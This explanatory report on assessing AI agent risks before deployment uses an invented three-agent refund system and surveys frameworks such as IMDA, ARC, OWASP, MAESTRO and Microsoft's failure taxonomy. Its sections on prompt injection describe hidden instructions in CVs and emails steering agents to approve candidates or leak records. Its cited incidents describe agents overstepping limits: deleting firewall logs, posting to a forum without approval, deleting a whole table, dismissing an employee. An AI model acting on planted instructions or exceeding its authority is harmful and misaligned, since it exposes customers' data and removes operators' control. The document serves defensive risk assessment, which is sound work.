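# Assessing the risks of AI agents before deployment: data exfiltration, unauthorised actions, hallucinated decisions and cascading failures

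## What is being assessed, and what the assessment must decide

An AI agent is a language model that plans steps and takes actions through tools to reach a goal. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text that a person can use or ignore, an agent may read a customer's file, change a database or send money, and its mistakes can take effect before anyone has seen them. Organisations therefore assess an agent before they give it live data and working permissions. The assessor works out what could go wrong, how likely each failure is and how much harm it would do. Someone then has to decide whether the organisation can accept the risk.

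### The parts of an agent

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), breaks an agent into its components. The model interprets input and produces the next step. Instructions are the text that sets the agent's role and limits. Memory holds information from the current task or earlier ones. Planning is the model's ability to lay out a series of steps and revise them. Tools are functions through which the agent reads or changes something outside itself, such as a database query or a payment, and one agent can serve as a tool for another. Protocols are shared formats for these interactions. The Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools, and the Agent2Agent Protocol connects agents to each other. IMDA also counts the controls (access limits, automatic checks, human approvals) and the logs as parts of the agent.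 An assessment that omits them does not describe the system intended for deployment.

Many systems use several agents. In a sequential arrangement, each agent's output becomes the next one's input. In a supervisor arrangement, one agent coordinates specialists and calls on them as needed. In a swarm, agents work at the same time and hand tasks to one another. Dividing the work lets a designer give each agent only the tools its job requires, but it also adds handovers, and each handover can pass on an error or a secret.

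The running example is an invented online retailer that wants agents to handle its refund requests. A Reader agent summarises each customer's email. A Decider looks up the customer's records and sets a refund of up to £500. A Payer makes the payment and emails the customer. The three agents work in sequence and handle 20,000 cases a month. A person must approve refunds above £200, which make up 10% of cases, or 2,000 a month. No one reviews the other 18,000 before payment. The system has access to 400,000 customer records, a payment key (the credential that lets it transfer money) and a long-term memory that carries information from one case to the next.

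### Action space and autonomy

An agent's action space is everything its tools and permissions allow it to do. Its autonomy is how far it decides when and how to act without human approval. The two can vary separately. IMDA gives the example of a software agent that searches and reads any file on its own but cannot write to any, so it has considerable autonomy but a small action space. Another agent can browse the web and modify files but needs a person's approval at each step, so it has a larger action space but less autonomy.

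IMDA describes four levels of human involvement, from strictest to loosest. At the first, a person reviews and approves every action. At the second, the agent needs approval at significant points, such as any write to a database, and the person can take over at any time. At the third, it needs approval only for critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount. At the fourth, people only observe, perhaps through an audit afterwards. The refund system is at the third level. Its approval rule limits the size of each unreviewed payment but not their total. A fault that set every refund to exactly £200 would pay out £4 million a month without triggering a review.

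An agent's risk depends on what it can do as well as how autonomous it is. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a fully autonomous agent that can only read carries less risk from its actions than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. The comparison excludes data leaks and theft through security flaws, and the paper adjusts separately for the data an agent may use. Both qualifications matter to the retailer, because an agent that can only read 400,000 customer records may well expose customers' private data, even though it cannot directly lose the company's money.

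The action space can also grow after the assessment. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, lists several changes that enlarge it, including the move from tools that observe to tools that act, and from tools that people write to tools that AI writes. The assessor's list of tools is out of date as soon as an agent makes a new one.

### Prompt injection and hallucination

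Two weaknesses of language models lie behind many agent failures. One is prompt injection, in which an agent reads content containing hidden instructions and follows them as if they came from its user or operator. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV. The candidate has hidden text in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

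Prompt injection works because the model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and predicts what comes next. Databases once had a similar problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker typed a database command into an ordinary form field. Engineers fixed it by keeping commands and data apart. A language model has no such boundary, and David C thinks a complete fix may never come. On this view, the impact of an attack depends on the agent's tools, so the assessor should consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to them. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that attacks succeeded against all 13 models in a public competition, most of them from 2025, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5%.

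Anyone can email the retailer, so anyone can send text to the Reader. The Reader has no payment tool, which reduces the risk, but its summary goes to the Decider and can include an instruction hidden in the email.

A model can hallucinate without being attacked. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements" and attributes them to the way developers train and grade models. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right if it guesses and no chance if it admits ignorance, so a test that counts only correct answers rewards guessing. OpenAI compared two of its models on a set of factual questions and found similar accuracy, 24% for the older model and 22% for the newer one. Accuracy alone doesn't show that the older model was wrong on 75% of the questions and the newer one on only 26%. The newer model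 made fewer errors because it declined to answer about half the questions.

An agent can hallucinate in its actions as well as in its text. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, find hallucinations in reasoning, execution, perception, memory and communication between agents, and note that they often span several steps. For example, the Reader might misread £40 as £400. The Decider might then look up the right order and apply the refund policy correctly, but still arrive at the wrong sum.

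### The four failure modes

Prompt injection and hallucination are causes. The assessment also needs clearly defined categories for their effects, or two assessors will classify the same event differently.

**Data exfiltration** is the movement of protected data to a party not entitled to it. It includes leaks with no attacker, although the word usually suggests theft. For example, the Payer might email a customer the address of another customer with the same name. Such leaks are common in tests. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark in which all users and agents cooperate, found no configuration with acceptable privacy. In *Capable but Careless* (2026), a test of agents that operate everyday computer applications, 12 of 15 leaked data in more than half the scenarios. The scenarios were deliberately hard, so the result is better for ranking agents than for predicting how often one will leak in use.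 Data can also leak outside the agent's final message. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, finds sensitive data in the queries an agent writes, the values it passes to tools and its written reasoning.

**An unauthorised action** is one outside the scope or approval rules set for the agent, whether or not its tools permit it. If the retailer's payment key works for any amount and the Payer sends £350 without approval, the payment is unauthorised. The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners give a similar case, in which an agent that installs software updates also deletes the firewall logs because a user outside the privileged IT group asked it to and its permissions allowed it. It is less clear whether the Decider breaks the approval rule if it splits a £360 refund into two payments of £180. The retailer has to settle that in writing before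 anyone can test for it. *Agent Reliability Profiles* proposes two explicit lists for this purpose, one of permitted actions and one of prohibited actions.

**A hallucinated decision** is a decision within the agent's authority that rests on something the agent made up or misread. For example, the Decider refunds £180 on the grounds that a parcel never arrived, although the record it has just read shows that it did. The Decider is allowed to refund £180, so no rule blocks the payment or triggers an alarm. Refunds can also be wrong for other reasons. If the customer lied about a broken kettle and the Decider had no way to know, that is fraud. If the Decider correctly applies a refund policy that is too generous, the policy is at fault. A correct refund still counts as hallucinated if the Decider invented the record behind it, because the next invented record could lead to a wrong refund.

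**A cascading failure** is one fault that spreads through other agents or systems and does more harm than it would alone. Suppose the Reader misreads one email and stores in long-term memory that the company now refunds all late deliveries in full. If the Decider relies on that note in the next 50 cases, the retailer has a cascade. If the Reader had instead misread 50 emails independently in a month, the retailer would have 50 separate errors. In IMDA's supply chain example, one hallucinated stock figure leads later steps to order far too much or too little.

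One event can involve several of these failures. For example, a hidden instruction in a customer's email might pass through the Reader's summary, lead the Decider to fetch other people's records and result in the Payer sending them out. This event would combine data exfiltration, unauthorised action and a cascading failure. A single decision cannot be both unauthorised and hallucinated as defined here, because an unauthorised decision is outside the agent's authority and a hallucinated one is within it, but one chain of events can easily contain both.

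An incident at Meta, which the press reported in March 2026, is a real case of overlap between risk categories. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471*, which draws on those reports, an internal agent posted inaccurate technical advice to a company forum without approval. *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026) reports Meta's confirmation that an agent's faulty guidance led an engineer to expose sensitive company and user data to employees. The exposure lasted about two hours, and the OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) gives the incident's internal severity rating as "Sev 1". If the reports are right, the post was an unauthorised action. The exposure was exfiltration, even though it was to Meta employees, because they had no right to the data. It is arguable whether the incident was a cascade,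 since the fault spread through a person. An assessor who files such an event under two or three headings must take care not to count its harm more than once.

### Likelihood, impact and the risk that remains

Risk combines likelihood and impact. Likelihood is the probability or frequency of a failure over a stated number of cases, attempts or months, and a figure without that number means little. At the retailer's volume, for example, a failure in one case out of 1,000 happens 20 times a month. Impact is the severity of the harm if the failure happens. IMDA lists factors that raise likelihood or impact, such as access to sensitive data and task complexity.

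Inherent risk is the risk before safeguards, and residual risk is what remains after them. Suppose the Decider gets 1% of the 2,000 larger refunds wrong each month, and the human approvers catch 15 of those 20 errors. The inherent rate is 20 errors a month and the residual rate is 5. The split depends on what the assessor counts as a safeguard. The £500 cap could be a safeguard or part of the basic design. Either choice is defensible, but the assessor has to state it so that readers can compare the figures with those from other assessments.

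There is always some residual risk, and it is hard to determine. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) give two reasons in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*: a filter trained on past attacks may miss a new one, and two capabilities may together create a risk that neither creates alone.

### Why the model alone is not enough

A model's developer may publish extensive safety tests, which the retailer should read, but they cannot cover the retailer's payment key, its approval threshold or what its memory holds. Khoo and colleagues cite research in which agents proved more prone to unsafe behaviour than the models they were built on. They also note that a hallucination might be tolerable in marketing copy but unacceptable in a legal setting. The Reader and the Payer could run on the same model and still carry quite different risks. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic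 Systems* (2025) says the possible extent of the damage depends on the sensitivity of the data and the scope of the agent's actions, both of which the deploying organisation largely controls.

IMDA warns that several agents together can behave in ways that testing each one alone would not predict. The assessment must therefore cover the whole deployed system, meaning all the agents with their instructions, tools, permissions, memory, data and human approvers, and it must be updated when that system changes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes an assessment template that organisations fill in before deployment and again at every change of authority. If the retailer raised the Decider's limit from £500 to £1,000, it would need to fill in the template again, even if the model stayed the same.

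### What the assessment produces

The first output is a risk register, the list of identified risks with their causes, scores, safeguards and owners. Khoo and colleagues build each entry from the part of the system where the risk starts, the way it fails and the harm that follows. One entry for the retailer might read: "An outsider manipulates the Reader through a customer email, and the Payer sends other customers' records to that outsider." The template in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* goes further and estimates expected harm for each class of action as a product:

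P(failure) × Exposure × Authority × Propagation

The register has to state all four factors. A reader can then see whether a high score comes from frequent failure or from the agent's wide authority, even where the numbers are rough.

The second output is test evidence, which consists of records of what the system did when someone tried to make it fail and how often it failed in ordinary use. The same template requires evidence in every row, not just an assertion. For example, a statement that a person approves all refunds above £200 needs supporting evidence, such as a log showing that the payment system refused when the Payer tried to send £350 without approval.

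The last output is a decision on whether to authorise the agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that conventional risk management requires a full list of a system's activities before anyone approves it. No one can write that list for an agent with a broad remit, so assessors refuse to authorise it, and many such systems remain experimental. Organisations usually respond by restricting the agent's actions until they can list them all, which rules out more open-ended uses. The refund system is already narrow enough to assess in this way. A person must still be accountable for the decision, because nobody can penalise an agent or hold it answerable.

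The decision can vary within a system. In one of IMDA's case studies, the software company Dayos scored each type of internal IT request by severity, reversibility and the feasibility of human review. Its agent now resolves password resets without an engineer, proposes fixes for failed connections but needs an engineer's approval to apply them, and does not handle security changes. The retailer could likewise deploy the Reader to assist its human staff while holding back the Payer.

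## Classifying the data an agent can reach

An agent can leak only what it can read, so the assessor first lists all the data the agent can reach: the stores it can query, the messages it receives or passes on, what it remembers, and the credentials it holds (passwords, keys or tokens that open other systems). The assessor labels each item by the harm its misuse would do and by who could have written it, then traces where the data can go.

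The inventory has to record all the data the agents can open, which may be far more than the designer expects them to use. The Decider needs one customer's record per case, but its database login may give it access to all 400,000. The inventory should also include logs. The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), from Spain's data protection authority, treats logs as a kind of shadow memory and warns that when a model serves several business processes, personal data from all of them accumulates in its logs. If an outside company runs the model, that company may hold a copy.

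### Rating the harm

The retailer can borrow its ratings from *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually known as FIPS 199, which the US standards institute, NIST, wrote for federal agencies. It rates each type of information for confidentiality (the harm if someone discloses it without authority), integrity (the harm if someone alters or destroys it) and availability (the harm if people cannot get at it). A rating is low if the effect on the organisation or on individuals would be limited, moderate if serious, and high if severe or catastrophic.

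NIST's companion guide, SP 800-60 (2008), turns the standard into four steps. The assessor identifies the types of information, gives each a provisional rating, adjusts the ratings for circumstances such as legal duties, and then rates the whole system. A single customer's record might come out as:

{(confidentiality, moderate), (integrity, moderate), (availability, low)}

The system's rating for each of the three objectives is the highest rating any item has for that objective, and its overall rating is the highest of those three. One item rated high therefore makes the whole system high, even if every other item is harmless. This rule stops an assessor from averaging away a serious danger, but it also gives a system with one dangerous item the same overall rating as a system with fifty. The retailer should therefore keep the separate ratings, which also show what it would gain by splitting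 the system. A Reader deployed without the payment key or the customer database would be rated on the emails alone.

These ratings measure only the size of the harm, and its probability is assessed later. This suits agents because a new model may change how often an address leaks, but not how much a leak harms the person who lives there.

### Legal classes

The law can raise a rating. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, and the UK's version of it define personal data as any information about an identified or identifiable living person. An order number counts if the retailer can use it to look up the buyer. The GDPR gives extra protection to special categories of data: genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation.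 An organisation may not process these unless a specific exception applies.

Other classes of data carry different duties. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, mainly binds care providers, insurers and their contractors. Card payment data falls under PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, which forbids merchants from keeping a card's security code after a payment has gone through. A trade secret has legal protection only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a leak can end that protection.

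None of these classes corresponds directly to a low, moderate or high rating. The retailer could set minimum ratings, say moderate for any personal data and high for special categories, and record its reasons. NIST's scheme grew out of security more than privacy. A working draft of NIST's *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Systems to Security Categories* (2024) proposes giving privacy more weight when agencies set the ratings.

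Although the retailer never asks about anyone's health, a customer may write that the kettle scalded her daughter, who is now in hospital, and the Reader's summary will pass this on to the Decider. A report on agentic AI by the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, lists the unintended use or inference of special category data among the new risks of agents (ICO, 2026).

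A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is a separate legal document that the GDPR requires when processing is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. It describes the processing, assesses whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks to individuals and the measures against them. According to the AEPD, using an agent does not always require a DPIA, but an organisation that already has one for a process should review it when an agent takes over part of the work. The ICO's report does not settle whether the retailer needs a DPIA either, because the regulator does not present the report as guidance, as the legal blog Inside Privacy notes. With 400,000 customers, largely automated decisions and health details arriving by email, the retailer would find it hard to justify not having one.

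A DPIA also covers harm that a security rating misses. For example, an agent might refuse a customer a refund because of an outdated note about them. That could harm the customer even though nobody stole, altered or blocked any data.

### What agents add

A credential is data that allows its holder to act. NIST's older guide says that password files and keys need protection at the level of the most sensitive data in the system. With an agent, the assessor must also ask which actions the credential allows. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised. A payment key that works for any amount and any account deserves a high rating. A key that can only return money to the card that paid for the order would do much less damage if misused. The retailer can also keep the key inside the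 payment tool, where the model never sees it. The Payer then cannot reveal the key in an email, but it can still spend money.

Memory moves data between people who have no connection with each other. The AEPD distinguishes memory that serves the whole organisation, one process, one case or one user, and describes designs ranging from a single shared store to full separation. The refund system's long-term memory is close to a single shared store, so a note about one customer's complaint can surface in another customer's case, and the agent can retrieve a credential supplied for one purpose when it needs one for another.

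Harmless items can become sensitive in combination. A delivery address and a request to hold parcels until the 20th each reveal little alone, but together they show which house is empty. An order history can suggest a pregnancy or an illness that the customer never mentioned. An agent makes such combinations more likely because it can search several data stores and summarise the results in one step. In NIST's final step, assessors review the ratings for the information taken together, and the retailer should do this for every set of items that one agent can read during a case.

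Incoming content also needs a trust label, because a confidentiality rating doesn't show whether an attacker could have planted the text. The public returns policy is harmless to disclose and only staff can edit it, whereas a customer's email may be both private and malicious. The trust label should record everyone who could have written the item, directly or indirectly.

### The refund system's data

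The table applies both labels to the refund system. The ratings are judgements, and another assessor might reasonably move some of them by one level.

| Data item | Sensitivity (confidentiality / integrity / availability) | Who can write it | Routes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming customer emails | High / moderate / moderate | Anyone | Reader's summary, memory, logs |
| Reader's summary | High / moderate / low | The Reader, and so anyone who emails | Decider, logs |
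| 400,000 customer records | High / moderate / moderate | Staff; customers can edit their own names, addresses and delivery notes | Decider's message to the Payer, memory, logs |
| Refund rules and approval threshold | Moderate / high / moderate | Authorised staff | Payer's email, logs |
| Long-term memory | High / high / low | The agents, and so anyone who emails | Any later case, then the Payer's email |
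| Payment key | High / high / moderate | Payment administrators | Payment tool; logs, if a fault prints it |
| Logs | High / moderate / low | The system, which copies in outsiders' text | Staff who read them; the model's provider, if it keeps them |

The emails get a high confidentiality rating because some of them contain health details and nobody has separated those from the rest. The customer store as a whole is also rated high, although a single record would be moderate. The approval threshold is mildly confidential, since a fraudster who knew it would ask for £199 to stay just below it. The threshold's integrity matters more than its confidentiality, because altering that one rule would affect every case.

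The overall rating is high. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to sensitive data. If the retailer followed that advice, it would not deploy the system with its current access.

### Tracing where the data can flow

Taint tracing follows the labels through the system. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built the method into FIDES, a Microsoft research system that applies it while an agent runs. An assessor can work through the same steps on paper:

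1. Label every source with the people who may read it and the people who could have written it.
2. Combine the labels whenever an agent reads more than one item. Someone may read the mixture only if they may read every part, so the assessor takes the overlap of the reader lists. Anyone who could write to one part could have influenced the whole, so the writer lists add together.
3. Give the agent's output the combined label of everything it has read. Nobody can reliably tell which part of the input shaped the output, so the method assumes that all of it did.
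4. Check the label before each tool call. A message may go only to people on the reader list. A consequential action, such as a payment, may go ahead only if everyone on the writer list is trusted.
5. Attach the label to whatever the call returns or stores, including notes in memory.

Suppose that customer A's email contains a hidden instruction, and it leads the Decider to fetch customer B's record. A and the refund staff (S) may read A's email, while B and the staff may read B's record. The overlap is:

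{A, S} ∩ {B, S} = {S}

From then on, only staff may read what the Decider writes, and a check in ordinary software would stop the Payer from emailing it to A.

The check works however the agent words the message. A filter that scans outgoing emails for B's address could miss a paraphrase. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a system that tracks which records an agent has opened and gives them all to its checker, which can then look for paraphrases, selective deletions and coded references. Some dangerous outputs contain no private data. An instruction to pay customer A £180 looks ordinary, and a reviewer could tell only from its history that a hidden command produced it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such methods, concludes that unsafe behaviour can come from influence as well as content.

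Under strict tracing, the payment rule in step 4 would also block every refund the retailer makes, because each one starts with an email from an outsider. Researchers call this problem label creep, where restrictions accumulate as the agent reads more, until it can do very little. FIDES reduces it by hiding untrusted text from the main model. A second model, which has no tools, reads the text and returns an answer in a fixed format. Unlike free text, a yes-or-no answer limits an attacker's influence to one bit.

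The retailer could apply the same idea by having the Reader return an order number and one of six refund reasons instead of a written summary. A hidden instruction would not fit into those fields, but a false claim still could, so the Decider would have to check any claim that a parcel never arrived against the delivery record.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks and prompt injection attacks. With suitable policies, it stopped every attack in the benchmark. With policies enforced, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic design when both used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used o1, a reasoning model. With the policy checks turned off, the extra machinery reduced performance by 6.3%. The guarantee depends on correct labels and covers only direct flows of data. If a hidden instruction told the Decider to do nothing when customer B lives in Leeds,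 customer A could learn that B lives there from receiving no message, and the check would have nothing to block.

### Two quick tests

Tracing every path takes time, and two simpler tests can find the worst ones first. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the developer Simon Willison (2025) warns against giving an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally all at once. With all three, an attacker can plant an instruction that makes the agent fetch the data and send it out. The data can leave through an email, a web request, an image that the agent loads or a link that it offers a user to click. Software companies have usually fixed such attacks by blocking the channel used to send the data out.

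Willison distrusts filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, and a rough calculation supports him. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who sent the retailer 20 different emails would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's trifecta. It allows an agent at most two of three abilities within a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing something or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, through human approval or another reliable check. The rule covers more than the trifecta, which deals only with stolen data. For example, it applies to a hidden instruction that triggers a false refund, even if no private data leaves the company.

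In the refund system, the path that meets all three conditions runs from the customer's email through the Reader's summary to the Decider's record search, and ends in the Payer's email. An assessor who checked each agent separately could miss it, because the Reader handles untrusted text but has no customer database, the Decider has the database but cannot contact anyone, and the Payer never sees the original email. All three would pass if the assessor treated messages between agents as trusted. An instruction from one email can also be saved in a memory note and take effect in a later case. Starting a new session does not prevent this if the new session reads the old note.

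Human approval covers only the larger refunds, so most cases have no supervision. Another of Meta's remedies, sending messages only to trusted recipients, works less well here than in an office, because the attacker may be a genuine customer and the Payer would send the stolen records to the address already on file. The retailer would do better to let the Decider open only the record for the case and to have the Payer fill in a fixed email template. An attacker could still trigger a payment, so ordinary software should also check each refund against the order, the amount paid and the delivery status.

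Passing either test does not make an agent safe. Meta states that its rule does not cover agents' mistakes, hallucinations or excessive privileges, and that a person may approve a warning without reading it. The AEPD regards the rule as a minimum for security and a starting point for data protection, which also requires that data be accurate and limited to what the task needs. Both tests are also yes-or-no, so an agent that can read one customer record gets the same result as one that can read 400,000.

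### How classification goes wrong

Labels go out of date. NIST's older guide calls for a review at least every three years, or sooner if the system or the business changes significantly. For an agent, such changes matter far more than the three-year schedule. Suppose only couriers could write delivery notes when the retailer labelled its database, and a website update then let customers edit them. The notes would look the same as before, but any of them could now contain a hidden instruction. The retailer should review the labels whenever it changes who can write to a field, as well as when it changes the agents.

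Free text such as emails, meeting notes and chat logs often has no label. It has no fixed fields, and there is too much of it for people to sort by hand. The AEPD suggests automated labelling and data loss prevention tools, which search text for personal or confidential details. The retailer would need to measure how well such a tool works on its own emails, and overall accuracy is a poor measure. Suppose 3% of the 20,000 monthly emails, or 600, mention someone's health. A tool that labelled every email "no health data" would be 97% accurate but would find none of the 600. A tool that caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 2% of the other emails would be about 98% accurate, but it would miss 30 emails a month, and about four in ten of its flags would be wrong.

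A small test would not settle the question either, because a random sample of 500 emails would contain only about 15 that mention health. Even if the tool found all 15, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 82%. The retailer needs to test the tool on a larger set of emails that people have already identified as containing health details, plus ordinary emails to count the false alarms. Until it has the results, it is safer to treat all free text as sensitive.

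An agent can often reach more data than its task requires, and labelling the data correctly does not reduce that access. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. The ICO likewise describes connections to databases that a task does not require as a sign of poor design. An agent may need only an answer drawn from the data, rather than the data itself. In one of the AEPD's examples, an organisation wants to know whether an employee is on an event's guest list. It could download the whole list or ask the organiser about that one person.

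The refund system needs at most 20,000 customer records a month, or 5% of those it can open. The retailer could replace the Decider's database login with a tool that returns only the record linked to the current case. The software, not the model, would have to choose that record, because otherwise a hidden instruction could make the model request a different one.

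## Listing the ways the system can fail

The data inventory records what an agent could leak or damage. The assessor then lists each way that could happen as an entry in the risk register. A usable entry gives the cause, the failure, the harm, the data or system affected, the existing safeguards and the owner. An entry such as "The AI might be hacked" is too vague to test, score or fix.

The register needs a separate entry for each cause of a failure, because a safeguard against one cause may not stop another. For example, the Payer might email a stranger's address to a customer because of a hidden instruction, or because two customers share a name. A filter for hidden instructions would not prevent the second error. Under safeguards, the assessor should count only checks that already work, because planned ones do not yet reduce the risk. The owner should be one named person with the authority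 to change the system or switch it off, because members of a team can each assume that someone else is watching.

The people who do the work today should help write the list. An engineer may know that the payment service sometimes times out, and a refund clerk may know that customers often quote the wrong order number, but neither is likely to think of the other's problem.

### The ARC framework

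GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, built the Agentic Risk and Capability framework (ARC) so that an organisation with many agents would not have to start each list from scratch. Khoo and colleagues trace every risk in ARC from an element of the system, through a failure mode, to a hazard.

An element can be a component, a part of the design or a capability. The components are the model, its tools, its instructions and its memory. Design covers how the agents connect, what roles and access rights they have, and how people monitor and trace the agents' actions. Capabilities are what the system can do on its own, and ARC lists 13. The three cognitive capabilities are planning, delegating to other agents and choosing tools. The seven interaction capabilities are conversing, handling images and sound, sending official communications, making business transactions, searching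 the internet, operating a computer and using other software interfaces. The three operational capabilities are running code, managing files and data, and administering systems.

Khoo and colleagues prefer listing an agent's capabilities to listing its tools because many tools do the same job and one tool may do several. A register arranged by tool would also go out of date with every new product.

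ARC's failure modes describe how a problem starts. In an agent failure, the agent performs poorly, behaves unreliably or pursues the wrong aim. In external manipulation, someone tricks the agent. In a tool or resource malfunction, something the agent relies on breaks, is compromised by an attacker or was inadequate from the start. Data exfiltration, by contrast, is an outcome that any of these failures could cause.

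The framework lists nine hazards. Four concern security: harm to data, to applications, to infrastructure and networks, and to identity and access management. Five concern safety: illegal activity, discriminatory or hateful content, inappropriate content, danger to users, and misrepresentation, which means spreading false information.

Khoo and colleagues give an example of each failure mode. In an agent failure, an agent that manages data may overwhelm a database with poor or repeated queries, which threatens applications and infrastructure. In external manipulation, a malicious website may plant instructions in an agent that searches the internet, which can lead to any of the hazards. In a tool malfunction, a badly built tool may fail to check a user's permissions before a privileged action, which endangers identity and access management.

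Combining 20 elements, three failure modes and nine hazards gives 540 possibilities, but many make no sense. For example, a tool malfunction cannot occur in instructions. Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only the risks that academic research or industry cases support, and their draft register has 46. This rule excludes speculation, but it also favours failures that someone has already studied. The retailer could keep a separate watch list of plausible risks and move one into the register when its own tests produce an example.

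GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* website separates baseline risks, which apply to every agent, from those that come with a particular capability. The draft register lists 18 baseline risks, which come from components and design, and 28 capability risks. The refund agents clearly generate content, send official communications, make business transactions and manage data. Those four capabilities carry 14 risks, so with the 18 baseline risks the retailer would start with at least 32.

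Each risk has suggested controls at three levels. For false or malicious content in an agent's memory, the essential control is a list of the kinds of information that agents may and may not store. The standard control is a filter on what agents write to memory, and the control for high-risk systems is a log of every change and its source.

ARC's designers acknowledge that it has not been evaluated empirically, so nobody knows whether teams that use it find more risks than teams that don't. Starting from one element at a time also makes it easy to miss a path that runs through several, such as the worst path in the refund system, which runs through all three agents.

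### Starting from attackers

Security teams usually begin with who might misuse the system and where they could get in. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, released its best-known list for agents in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, give the categories as:

1. agent goal hijack
2. tool misuse
3. identity and privilege abuse
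4. supply chain vulnerabilities
5. unexpected code execution
6. memory and context poisoning
7. insecure communication between agents
8. cascading failures
9. exploitation of people's trust in agents
10. rogue agents

Most of the categories include a real incident. The example for goal hijack is EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts turned an AI assistant into a means of stealing data. The list would lead the retailer to examine the notes that carry over between cases and the Reader's summary, which the Decider accepts without checking.

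Some of the categories cover more than attacks. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* includes ambiguous prompts among the causes of tool misuse. *Cascading Failures*, a training course from the security company Snyk, explains that this category depends on how a fault spreads, and that the fault may be a hallucinated decision. But suppose the Decider invents an item on one order and refunds £90 for it. The refund fits none of the ten categories well, because nobody has hijacked the agent, the payment tool has worked properly and the error has not spread. Such errors may be far more common than attacks. OWASP (2025) presents the ten as the most critical security risks, so it would be a mistake to use them as the whole register.

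In MAESTRO, a framework from an industry body called the Cloud Security Alliance, the assessor looks for threats in each layer of the technology. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) describes seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents and users. Checking each layer turns up threats in places that the refund team might not consider part of the agent. In the observability layer, for example, an attacker can tamper with monitoring data to hide an incident. Other threats, such as attackers manipulating agent marketplaces, hardly concern a retailer with three agents of its own. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), which went out for open review in June, has ten layers, so an assessor should record which version they used.

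Security lists tend to give too little weight to errors that involve no attacker, partly because of how the field defines security. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* treats security as protection against adversaries and safety as the prevention of harm from any source, including honest mistakes. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to plan the day efficiently and the agent cancels a doctor's appointment.

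*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) groups failures under safety, alignment, transparency, privacy and governance. Only one of its 12 illustrative examples mentions an attacker. The others include a loop that makes 10,000 unintended calls to another system, an agent that deletes active files because they match the word "old", and a new session that recalls an earlier user's health data.

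### Starting from observed failures

Microsoft's AI Red Team attacks the company's own AI systems to find their weaknesses. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) reports that, for its 2025 taxonomy, the team catalogued failures from its tests of agents and refined the list with colleagues and outside developers. In *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, Bryan, Severi and colleagues sort 27 failure modes by whether they concern security or safety and whether they are new with agents or familiar from earlier AI. They state that the list is not exhaustive.

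Sixteen of the 27 failures concern security. The safety failures include hallucination and misinterpreted instructions. In one scenario, an agent invents a melting point and damages laboratory equipment. In another, a user discussing a single database record says "get rid of it", and the agent deletes the whole table. The distinction between security and safety is not always clear. "Excessive agency" is classed as a security failure, yet its scenario has no attacker. A manager asks for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent dismisses the employee.

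Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven failure modes after a year of further red-team tests. All seven concern attacks or information that helps an attacker, such as compromised plugins, false claims of authority between agents, and on-screen text that an agent reads but people cannot see. Red teams test systems by attacking them, so a team that instead reviewed ordinary work, such as a month of refunds, would compile a different list.

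The Microsoft and OWASP lists are also not fully independent, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. Two of Microsoft's red-team researchers, Pete Bryan and Daniel Jones, served on OWASP's expert review board, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues note that Microsoft's taxonomy refers to OWASP's earlier threat guide. A risk's absence from both lists is therefore little evidence that it is unimportant.

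### Hazard analysis from engineering

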